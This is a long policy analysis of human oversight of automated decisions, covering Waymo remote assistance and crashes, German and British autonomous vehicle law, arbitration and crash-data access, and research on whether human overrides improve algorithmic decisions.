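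Reports conflict on how many cars were stranded. Walford puts the number of stalled Waymo cars at nearly 1,600, almost twice the 829 that Waymo says were in the area. The higher figure may be a count of stops rather than cars, since one car could stop several times. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), a Waymo representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which its cars obstructed emergency vehicles, but declined to say how many had stalled. San Francisco told the regulator of three cases in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response. It also described long waits for emergency dispatchers and acknowledged that its records were incomplete.

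Waymo then began giving its cars information about power failures so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. The cars therefore send fewer questions to remote agents when the agents are busiest, but this also removes a human check in unusual conditions. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars were again involved in gridlock in San Francisco, though remote assistance may have had nothing to do with the cause. The mayor then asked for statewide rules on driverless cars during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

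### Germany's technical supervisor

German law defines the remote person's powers more precisely. The Road Traffic Act, amended in 2021, requires a natural person to provide technical supervision for a vehicle with an autonomous driving function. Section 1d defines this supervisor as a person who can deactivate the vehicle during operation and approve driving manoeuvres. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously.

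The next two sections of the Act set out the duties of the vehicle and its supervisor. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must first bring itself to a minimal risk condition. It must then propose manoeuvres and send the supervisor enough data to judge them. The supervisor assesses the situation and may approve one. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre, the vehicle must check it and must not carry it out if it would endanger anyone. The supervisor must also deactivate the driving function as soon as the vehicle signals that this is necessary.

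This arrangement makes the supervisor's responsibility clearer. In Austin, the agent answered a question about a bus's lights, and the software decided what to do with the answer. In Germany, a supervisor has to approve a proposal to drive past a stopped bus. That might have made the danger more obvious, because the supervisor would have been thinking about children crossing and not only about the lights.

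The German rules would not necessarily have prevented the mistake. They require a proposal when the vehicle detects that it would have to break a traffic rule, but the Austin car was still checking whether a rule applied. The check for danger might also have shown a clear road. Because the supervisor need not watch continuously, the power to deactivate a car does little about an error that neither the car nor a person has detected.

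### Which answer should prevail

When a person and the software disagree, the company could always follow the person, always follow the software, or follow whichever is more cautious. The Austin facts support the third rule, but the other incidents show its limits.

| Rule | Austin, January 2026 | The software fault of autumn 2025 | A dark junction in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human prevails | The car passes the bus | No help unless the car asks | The car waits for an answer, then follows it |
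| The machine prevails | The car stays only if its own estimate favours staying | The car passes the bus | The car treats the junction as a four-way stop |
| The more cautious answer prevails | The car stays | No help unless the car asks | The car stays if either is unsure |

Following the human would have failed in Austin because the human was wrong. Following the machine might have worked there, depending on how the car's software assessed the scene after the car stopped, but it would also have let the previous autumn's faulty software drive cars past buses. The more cautious rule would have kept the Austin car stopped, but it could not have corrected the autumn fault, since Waymo's recall report describes the software choosing to proceed and mentions no request for human advice.

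If companies applied the cautious rule everywhere, a car's decision to stay would always override an agent's advice to go, so agents could no longer release a car that had stopped because it was unsure. At a dark junction, the car could then block the road for hours, even to a fire engine, so stopping is not always the more cautious choice. A school bus is different because it eventually pulls in its stop arms and leaves, so the car can wait without needing an agent to release it.

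A better rule would let an agent make the car more careful at any time, but require stronger evidence before an answer could cancel a stop that the law may require. The earlier arithmetic on new evidence shows why. Suppose the car puts a 90% probability on the bus having active signals, and agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time:

- Odds of active signals before the answer: 0.90 ÷ 0.10 = 9
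- Odds after one "No": 9 × (0.02 ÷ 0.98) = 0.18
- Probability after one "No": 0.18 ÷ 1.18, or about 16%

If passing a loading bus is 50 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the car should wait whenever the probability of active signals is above about 2%. It should therefore wait after a single "No", even from an agent who is nearly always right. A second, independent "No" would reduce the probability to about 0.4%, low enough for the car to go.

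Two agents who look at the same unclear video may make the same mistake, so the second should get a fresh view and separate questions about the bus and its lights. Waymo would also need enough agents for the extra work. It could limit the second check to school buses, red lights and other cases where the law requires a stop, and skip it when an emergency official needs the road cleared.

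## Settling disputes after a self-driving car crash

After a self-driving car hits someone, people need to know what happened, who should pay, whether the car broke a rule and whether its software must change. In the United States, different bodies answer these questions, and answering one does not settle the others. For example, a car can stay under the speed limit and still drive too fast for a street full of children. A company can also pay an injured passenger without anyone establishing why its car crashed.

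| Question | Who answers it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The NTSB, in the few road crashes it investigates; otherwise police, insurers and the company | Who must pay, and whether anyone will act on the NTSB's recommendations |
| Who pays? | The parties by agreement, an arbitrator or a court | Whether other cars with the same software are safe |
| Did the car break a rule? | Police allege a violation; in California, the DMV then reviews it | Compensation |
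| Must the software change? | NHTSA, through recalls; state regulators, through permits | Compensation |

A mediator could in theory help the parties agree on all four, including a shared account of the crash and a change to the software. But the company would have to consent to each part, and no regulator would have to accept the result. An arbitrator can decide who pays but can't recall a fleet or withdraw a permit. Deciding who pays may require deciding what happened, but those findings apply only to that claim.

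Congress has not passed a law on who is liable when a self-driving car crashes, so injured people rely on state law, according to *Self-Driving Vehicles*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. They can allege negligence, meaning that the company did not take reasonable care in running its service, or a product defect, such as a driving system that was unsafe as designed. The SELF DRIVE Act, a federal bill introduced in February 2026, would require manufacturers to submit detailed safety arguments but not create new liability rules.

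### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front. The Waymo braked from 17 mph but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

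A remote agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police. Moving a car after a crash can be dangerous. In October 2023, another driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car from Cruise, then a rival robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian and stopped, then moved again and dragged the person 20 feet. In Santa Monica, the girl had already walked away when the agent directed the car to move.

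The NTSB's account of the crash draws on the car's cameras and on a school surveillance camera, which Waymo does not control. An earlier account, NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), says the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB describes a queue. Waymo told NHTSA about the crash the same day, but the public first heard of it five days later from the company's blog post, according to Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026). The NTSB lists Waymo and the Santa Monica police as parties to its investigation, but not the girl's family.

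The NTSB will not determine who pays. If the family makes a claim, they can negotiate with Waymo or its insurer, or go to court.

The car was below the posted limit when the crash happened, in a 25 mph school zone about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph one. The NTSB has not published the car's speed inside the slower zone. Even below the limit, the car could still have broken California's basic speed law, which forbids driving faster than is reasonable for the conditions.

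**Must the software change?** On 28 January, NHTSA opened an investigation covering an estimated 3,067 cars. The agency is examining whether the car in the crash used "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with children and a crossing guard nearby, and what it did after the impact.

### Which driver makes a fair comparison

Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit a girl. The company's model predicts that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The Robot Report notes that this is difficult to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

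In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman (2026) objects that careful drivers avoid crashes by anticipating danger as well as reacting quickly. They would slow down at a busy school drop-off before any child ran out. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Koopman adds that such a driver might have taken a different route.

Waymo's own figures show how much the starting speed matters. If two cars brake equally hard, the distance each needs to slow down is proportional to the fall in the square of its speed:

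- Waymo's car: 17² − 6² = 253
- The human driver in Waymo's model: 17² − 14² = 93

The Waymo braked over enough distance to stop from about 16 mph (√253). The human in the model, who reacts later, had enough distance to stop from a little under 10 mph (√93). A human passing the queue at 9 mph should therefore have stopped before reaching the girl, and a Waymo travelling at 15 mph, the limit that had applied 40 feet earlier, should have too.

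This rough calculation uses rounded speeds and assumes steady braking. It leaves out the extra distance a slower car would still have ahead of it when its brakes engaged, so it probably understates the benefit of slowing down. The girl was also crossing from the car's left and had almost cleared its path when its right side hit her, so a slower car might have arrived after she had passed.

Waymo's comparison starts both drivers at 17 mph, although the choice of speed is the main thing in dispute. The car may have reacted better than a human would have, as Waymo's model indicates, but that doesn't show that the car was driving carefully enough beforehand.

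Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026), an essay by a supporter of driving automation, is sympathetic to Koopman's standard but raises several objections. Good drivers differ in how much they slow down, so after any crash someone can claim that the car should have gone slower. Companies might respond by avoiding busy streets. Delaying cars that are already safer than the average driver also leaves more trips to drunk, tired and distracted people.

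The hindsight objection is weak here, because the school, the queue and the time of day were obvious before the girl appeared. The essay proposes setting firm requirements in advance for places such as school zones and construction sites, and having regulators make clear that a crash elsewhere does not automatically mean the system was at fault. A speed limit for passing queues outside schools at drop-off time would be easy to write into software, and an arbitrator could check whether the car obeyed it without guessing what a careful driver would have done.

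The standard for judging a self-driving car after a crash depends on whether the dispute is about compensation or changes to the software. For compensation, the driving of a careful and competent human is a sensible minimum standard, because an injured person should not lose protection when software replaces the driver. For changes to the software, it is better to compare the car's driving with the best the system could reasonably have done. Because its sensors can cover every direction and it isn't subject to fatigue, a self-driving car may be able to avoid crashes that a careful human could not. If it fails to avoid such a crash, the company should fix the fault even if it owes nobody money.

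A neutral decision-maker would need several kinds of evidence to make either comparison:

- The camera, lidar and radar recordings, which show when the girl became visible and when the car began to brake.
- The software's record of what it detected and predicted, including whether it allowed for a child hidden behind the queue.
- The speeds that the software considered, its reason for choosing 17 mph, and its speed in the 15 mph zone.
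- The remote agent's messages and the times they were sent.
- Simulations of the same scene with the same software at lower starting speeds.

A reviewer could judge how well the car reacted from the recordings alone. To judge how cautious it was, the reviewer would also need the car's predictions and speed choices, which only the company has.

### What passengers agree to

Waymo's terms (2023) require account holders to take most disputes, including injury claims, to confidential and binding arbitration. One arbitrator from JAMS, a private dispute resolution company, hears the case in the customer's home county and can award anything a court could. Ryan Cowan, a personal injury lawyer, writes in *Get way more money on your Waymo cases* (2026) that the clause was still in the terms when he opened an account in March 2026.

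Customers can opt out of Waymo's arbitration clause by email, but only within 30 days of first accepting the terms. Someone who opens an account in January and gets hurt in April has missed the deadline. That customer can still go to small claims court, and the clause exempts claims over sexual assault or harassment by Waymo's staff.

Arbitration has some advantages for a passenger with a modest claim. A passenger who brings a case pays no more than $250 of JAMS's fees and Waymo pays the rest, though each side pays its own lawyers. Each side can obtain relevant information from the other. Waymo's terms cap its liability at the price of the ride, except for injuries to the extent that Waymo's negligence or a defect caused them.

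Other injured people are in a different position:

| Injured person | Where the claim is likely to go |
|---|---|
| Account holder who did not opt out | Arbitration, or small claims court |
| Guest on someone else's booking | Uncertain |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or other driver without an account | Court |

Waymo states in its terms that they bind guests, but a guest may never have seen them. Cowan expects courts to consider whether the guest knew about the clause, had a chance to read it, often rode as a guest or was a child. Waymo also tells the account holder to make sure guests agree to the terms, which is easy to forget when friends are getting into a car.

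The Santa Monica girl was a pedestrian and too young to hold an account, so the clause should not stop her family from suing. The case is harder for an adult pedestrian who has a Waymo account, because the clause covers disputes "related to" Waymo's services, and the company could argue that this includes being hit by one of its cars. If that argument succeeded, the pedestrian would lose the right to a jury because they had once taken a Waymo taxi, which would be a strange result.

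A passenger may also agree to arbitration through another company's terms. Motional's *Liability Waiver* sends disputes over rides booked through Uber to arbitration under Uber's terms, and treats riding in the car as agreement.

Under the Federal Arbitration Act, which governs Waymo's clause, a court can overturn an award on narrow grounds such as corruption, clear bias or an arbitrator exceeding their powers. An ordinary mistake about the facts or the law is generally not enough. If an arbitrator misreads the sensor logs and wrongly blames a passenger, a court will probably let the award stand.

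Privacy also makes it harder to learn from crashes. Suppose the same braking fault injures 20 passengers in different cities. Waymo's terms do not let one arbitrator combine their claims, so 20 arbitrators might each see a single crash. The company would know about all 20, but each passenger's lawyer might not know about the others. Regulators would still receive crash reports, because arbitration doesn't remove the duty to file them, but they might not see the expert evidence and internal documents from the hearings.

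### Arbitration between insurers

Insurers use a separate kind of arbitration to settle bills between themselves. After a collision, a driver's insurer often pays for the repairs first and then tries to recover the money from the other side, a process called subrogation. Many American insurers have agreed to send these disputes to Arbitration Forums, a non-profit that serves the industry, instead of suing each other.

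Suppose a robotaxi and a family car collide, and the family's insurer pays $12,000 for repairs, then claims the money back from the robotaxi's insurer. An arbitrator reads the papers, puts 70% of the fault on the robotaxi and awards $8,400. Arbitration is quick and cheap, and the family already has its car back. But the family takes no part in the argument, and the arbitrator has no power over the software. Both insurers must also have signed up for the process or agree to use it. A robotaxi company that covers its own losses would have to join separately.

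The size of the award depends on evidence that one side may not have. Mike Nelson, writing in the insurance trade publication Carrier Management, describes two crashes in ordinary cars. The drivers gave almost the same account, saying that the car had gone out of control by itself. In one case, the data showed that the driver had pressed the accelerator and never braked. In the other, the automation had steered the car out of its lane. An arbitrator who had only the drivers' statements could easily have decided both cases the same way.

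Nelson thinks an investigation that ignores such data is becoming hard to defend as reasonable, but acknowledges that manufacturers hold the data. Axios' *Insurers weigh who to blame when a self-driving car crashes* reports that no US regulation or industry-wide standard gives insurers access to vehicle logs.

### British law and access to crash data

British law separates paying the victim from finding out who was at fault. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim, who does not have to prove that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Compensation can be lower if the victim was partly to blame, and the insurer can limit what it owes a policyholder who altered the software or failed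 to install an update they should have known was critical to safety.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives and lets regulators penalise that company or require it to correct a problem. It also provides for government inspectors, who investigate incidents to reduce future risks but do not decide blame or liability. The Act sets the required level of safety by reference to "careful and competent human drivers", the comparison Koopman wants for the Santa Monica crash.

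Under these rules, a girl hit in London could therefore receive money from the insurer while inspectors looked into the cause, without first having to win an argument about the 17 mph speed. For someone with medical bills, that is a better starting point than the American system, although it does not make the evidence easier for the insurer to get.

Yousif Al-Ani of Thatcham Research, a British motor research centre, told Insurance Times (2026) that claims handling for self-driving cars was "not going to work" as things stood in April 2026. The legislation allows insurers to access incident data but does not require companies to provide it. The operator may have deleted the data by the time it answers an insurer. Any remaining data may be in a format that only the company's engineers can read.

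Polly Sayers, a legal adviser quoted in the same article, warns that manufacturers may also refuse to share data on the grounds of trade secrets. Insurers have a financial interest in easier access, because it would help them recover money from manufacturers. Their complaint is still fair, because a right to recover the cost of a crash is worth little if the only party with the evidence can withhold it. Much of the 2024 Act depends on further regulations, and insurers want those regulations to make data sharing compulsory. Sayers suggests that the rules should specify what data companies must record, how long they must keep it and how they must disclose it after a claim.

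In American courts, a judge can order disclosure. Cowan advises lawyers to write to the company immediately after a crash and ask it to preserve the sensor data, video and remote assistance logs. A company worried about trade secrets can ask the judge to restrict who may see them. These procedures give a claimant with a lawyer a real chance of obtaining the evidence, but a person with a bruised arm and a $900 bill is unlikely to find the effort worthwhile.

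A company may not voluntarily give even a regulator the whole record. After the 2023 Cruise crash, the California DMV withdrew the company's permit following claims that Cruise had paused the video before the part where its car dragged the pedestrian, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

### California's notices of noncompliance

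California's notices of noncompliance concern whether a car broke a traffic rule. According to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a police officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers, gives it to a company representative at the scene or sends it to the company. The manufacturer must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review because the car appeared to put someone at risk.

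The DMV can ask for video and for data on the car's speed, braking, steering and distance from whatever it might have hit. The DMV told reporters it would investigate each notice and decide what the company must do, according to The Washington Times (2026). If the company can't fix the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit.

This gives an independent body access to some of the evidence that insurers want. But a notice carries no set penalty, and an injured person receives nothing from it. According to the Assembly's briefing, police also do not have to send the DMV a copy, and it is unclear how they could check whether the company has forwarded the notice. A company that fails to forward it risks its permit, but only if the DMV finds out. Having officers send a copy directly to the DMV would largely solve this problem.

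Regulators can demand changes without a crash or a notice. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The problem continued, and the DMV barred the company's cars from California freeways starting 11 November after three of them entered a closed construction area on Highway 101 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit.

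The ban shows why the recall alone did not settle whether the software was safe. It also shows the value of the intermediate penalties that California adopted in 2026. Before then, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so it had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet in August 2023.

Members of the public can also raise concerns about software. In September 2026, someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate Tesla robotaxis for allegedly speeding in active school zones, and supplied three video links. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records that the agency opened a review of the petition on 9 October. NHTSA can still refuse to investigate further.

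### Software that assigns fault

Software can also help decide who caused a crash. In *CrashML Analyzer*, Rwejuna, Majid and colleagues (2026) analysed 563 California crash reports from 2019 to 2024. They found that the self-driving vehicle was not at fault in 69.4% of cases and fully at fault in 22.6%, which leaves 8% in between or undetermined. They then trained three models to reproduce these fault assignments from the reports. The models' answers matched the assignments 96% of the time on average, compared with about 69% for a program that always answered "not at fault".

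However, the companies that operate the cars submit these reports. The 96% measures how well the models matched the faults assigned from the reports, not how often they identified who caused the crash. If a company's report leaves out that its car braked for no reason, the assigned fault may be wrong, and a model can reproduce that mistake.

Outside accounts of a crash can be less certain than the company's. In May 2024, a car hit a Waymo from behind on a Los Angeles freeway. Waymo said the other car was going about 86 mph in a 65 mph zone. The police believed that speed was a factor but could not say which vehicle was at fault, according to The Machine Record's *A speeding car struck a Waymo vehicle in autonomous mode from behind*. Waymo may well have been right, since its car had sensors and the police arrived later. But someone would need to check the sensor data before treating Waymo's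 account as a finding.

Legal fault is also a poor guide to whether software needs fixing. The Assembly's briefing cites research in which 58% of self-driving car crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. People usually blame the driver behind in these crashes. But federal investigators looked into Cruise after complaints that its cars braked too hard, and the company recalled its software. A fault model might have found Cruise's cars not at fault in many of the crashes that revealed the braking problem.

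The Santa Monica crash would be hard for such a model for a similar reason. Rwejuna and colleagues list the location of the damage, the vehicles' movements, and the weather, road and lighting as important factors. In Santa Monica, these were a dented or scuffed front corner, a pedestrian crossing midblock, a dry road and clear daylight. These details are of little help in judging whether 17 mph was too fast beside a school queue, and the model could take the queue into account only if the company's report described the scene.

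The researchers suggest that their tool could give an early indication of fault and might replace tedious manual review. It is reasonable to use it for sorting hundreds of old reports, but not for deciding a claim, because the injured person did not write the report and may never have seen it. The tool has no official standing, so there is no finding to appeal. If an insurer used it to refuse payment, the injured person would have to dispute the refusal with the insurer or sue. Either way, they would need the company's report, the model's output and the car's recordings to show where the mistake was.

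## Whether human overrides make decisions better

Laws that require a human reviewer usually assume that the reviewer will improve the decisions. The argument has four premises:

1. Automated systems make errors.
2. People can recognise some of those errors.
3. People override the system mainly when it is wrong.
4. The errors they correct outweigh the new ones they add.

Nobody seriously disputes that systems make errors, but how often they do so determines how good a reviewer has to be. Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer who corrects half of those errors removes 50. If the same reviewer also overturns 5% of the 900 correct decisions, that adds 45 errors, and the total falls by only five. At 6%, the reviewer adds 54 errors and makes things worse. If e is the system's error rate, overrides reduce the number of errors only when:

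share of wrong decisions overridden ÷ share of right decisions overridden > (1 − e) ÷ e

If a system is wrong 10% of the time, a reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong decision as a right one to correct more errors than they introduce. If the system is wrong half the time, the reviewer only has to be more likely to override a wrong decision than a right one. These thresholds assume that all errors are equally bad. If a wrong refusal does four times as much harm as a wrong approval, the required ratio for a reviewer of refusals is only a quarter as large.

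### Whether people notice that the machine is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. They could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, and all had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate such advice critically. Half received the advice unaltered. For the rest, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases.

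The doctors given flawed advice scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The advice contained errors in only half of their cases, so if those errors did not affect their other answers, their scores on the affected cases were about 28 points lower.

It may help to warn reviewers when a particular piece of advice looks unreliable. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with a similar design, 72 doctors received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Some also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each piece of advice, based on judgements by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors who saw only the advice, although the plausible range is 1.4 to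 13.9. The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which one helped.

Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

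The evidence that more time also helps reviewers is weaker than Cigna's 1.2-second reviews might suggest. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, participants compared faces with the help of a simulated recognition system. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell by 44.4% under high time pressure and by 31.1% under low pressure. That difference was not statistically significant, and the system made only two errors at each level of pressure. Most participants failed to correct the system even when they had longer, so time may not be enough for a proper review, though it may be necessary.

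People do notice some errors. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an experiment on advice about manoeuvres, participants followed the software 75.3% of the time when it was right and 56.6% of the time when it was wrong. They rejected 43.4% of the wrong advice and 24.7% of the right advice, a ratio of about 1.8. By the formula above, overrides at those rates would reduce errors only if the software were wrong more than about 36% of the time. Making the software more transparent did not significantly change how often participants followed its wrong advice.

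### Whether people override in the right cases

The best-known evidence in favour of overrides comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored most reports from 1 to 20. If the score for the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation. A fault then fed wrong values into the tool, often zeros, so some of the scores workers saw were too low or too high.

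In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and studied 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. The investigations supported their judgement, as more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

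Workers were worse at spotting exaggerated risk. They investigated 66% of the reports that the tool marked for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake. The supervisor rule may partly explain this, because it made closing a report harder. The workers' success with low scores is more relevant to insurance, because a wrongful denial often means that software has underestimated a patient's need.

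The workers had advantages that many insurance reviewers lack. They could hear or read what the caller had said, and they could still see the correct data in the county's records. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these advantages mattered but could not test them separately. Newer staff who have only worked with a score might not do as well.

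In remote driving support, people seem to rely heavily on the car's own reports. Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, asked 24 people to watch simulated fleets of three to nine self-driving cars and assign a remote operator to any car that was stuck. Participants provided help 92% of the time when a car requested it and held back 94% of the time when it did not. Most stops needed no help, so the 94% mainly reflects correct restraint and is weak evidence of whether people would notice when a car's report was wrong.

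The longer a car stood still, the more likely participants were to intervene, whether or not it needed help. More than half of their needless interventions involved cars that were picking up or dropping off passengers. When the researchers withheld the amber border that normally appeared after ten seconds, participants intervened more often, both when the car needed help and when it did not. One participant explained that a long silence made the stop look more and more like a malfunction.

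Coventry University, where Bogg and Birrell work, found that people monitored best when they had about five vehicles to watch, according to the IoT M2M Council's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor?* That figure does not apply directly to Waymo's agents, who do not watch the fleet. The Coventry participants also did not have to answer factual questions like the one about the school bus in Austin. A test of that task would need to include questions whose obvious answer is wrong.

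Overrides can also vary with the characteristics of the person being judged. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes Stevenson and Doleac's study of criminal sentencing, in which a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted whether the judge departed from the algorithm's advice. Race is not a legitimate reason for leniency, though age could be. The overall override rate, whether high or low, would not show this problem.

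### Whether the corrections outweigh the new errors

Two randomised trials in American child protection show that access to a risk score can improve people's decisions. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied 4,681 cases in which teams of about five social workers chose which families to investigate. The teams could consult a score for a randomly selected group of families. Children in that group later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the control group, though the teams investigated the same share of families in both groups. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, followed 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. When supervisors had a score, they directed more services and foster placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell.

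These trials added software to human judgement, so they don't directly show whether adding human judgement to software improves decisions. A trial could test that by letting the score decide some cases alone. Legal and practical obstacles prevented Grimon and Mills from doing this, so they used their data to estimate how a score would have done without human oversight. They concluded that people using the score probably did better. The teams' notes suggest that this was because the score condensed the family's history into a number, and the teams then spent more of the discussion on recent changes at home, which the score did not capture. The benefits were largest in complicated cases.

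The experiment closest to claims review concerns debt collection. In Los Angeles, when someone is sued over a debt and does not respond, court staff have about four minutes to check whether the creditor's papers meet more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases that the court had approved and found that 4% had defects serious enough to have prevented any judgment. They then built a language-model assistant that recommends an answer on each requirement and quotes the supporting passages from the file.

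They tested it on 66 law students, who had up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often than students without it and took about a quarter less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they also accepted some that unaided students had got right. The experiment also allows a comparison with the software alone, and three of the seven requirements show the range:

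| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the creditor sued in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Amount requested matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Most of the improvement over unaided students came from the software. The students then added one to three points on six of the seven requirements and took away two on the other. Worledge and colleagues did not find the students' contribution statistically significant. Still, quoted evidence is more useful to a reviewer than a bare recommendation because the reviewer can check it. This approach suits the task because most answers are somewhere in the papers, but a file may contain no passage that settles whether a patient can manage at home.

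Evidence from bail hearings is much less favourable to human overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant, and the judges overrode it in 18% of cases. Their decisions are hard to compare with the algorithm's because nobody can observe how a detained person would have behaved if released. However, the court assigned judges almost at random, and lenient judges release people whom stricter judges would detain. Outcomes across many judges therefore help to show how the wider group of defendants would have behaved if released.

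They then estimated how the algorithm would have performed if it had released the same share of defendants as each judge. The judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Some 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges made overrides that were no better than random choices.

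The better judges were no more experienced than the others but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing that a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, detaining more low-risk people with no detectable improvement in outcomes.

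The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which researchers consider small.

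The average conceals a large difference. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person made its results worse by 0.54. One of the studies they cite illustrates both patterns with the same set-up:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
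| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the AI. Adding an explanation or a confidence level to the AI's answer made no significant difference on average. Results vary so much between experiments that the average poorly predicts the result in any one workplace.

The models in those experiments are also old. As AI improves, it will outperform people on more tasks, and a human with the final say could then do harm more often. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 doctors that already suggested this. Doctors with access to a language model had a median score of 76% and doctors without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors. The doctors with access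 lost accuracy by using its answers too little, the opposite of automation bias.

People can recognise some of the software's errors in almost every setting researchers have studied, but their overrides clearly improve on its decisions only where they have relevant information or skills that it lacks.

### What carries over to an appeal

An appeal reviewer usually has more information than the people in these experiments. The bail judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and in which they rarely asked the defendant a question. Their poor results are strong evidence against overriding on a hunch, but weak evidence about how well a reviewer decides after receiving a therapist's new report and talking to the patient.

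| Finding | Does it apply to an appeal? |
|---|---|
| People accept wrong advice once they have seen it | Probably, if the file shows the software's answer or the first reviewer's conclusion |
| Some reviewers are much better than others | Probably, and patients generally cannot choose their reviewer |
| 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm | Not as an estimate, because the judges mostly worked from a report without hearing the defendant |
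| A person makes a better AI's decisions worse | Only if the reviewer has no important evidence that the AI lacked |
| Call workers noticed scores that were too low | Yes, if the reviewer has the full records and the patient's own account |

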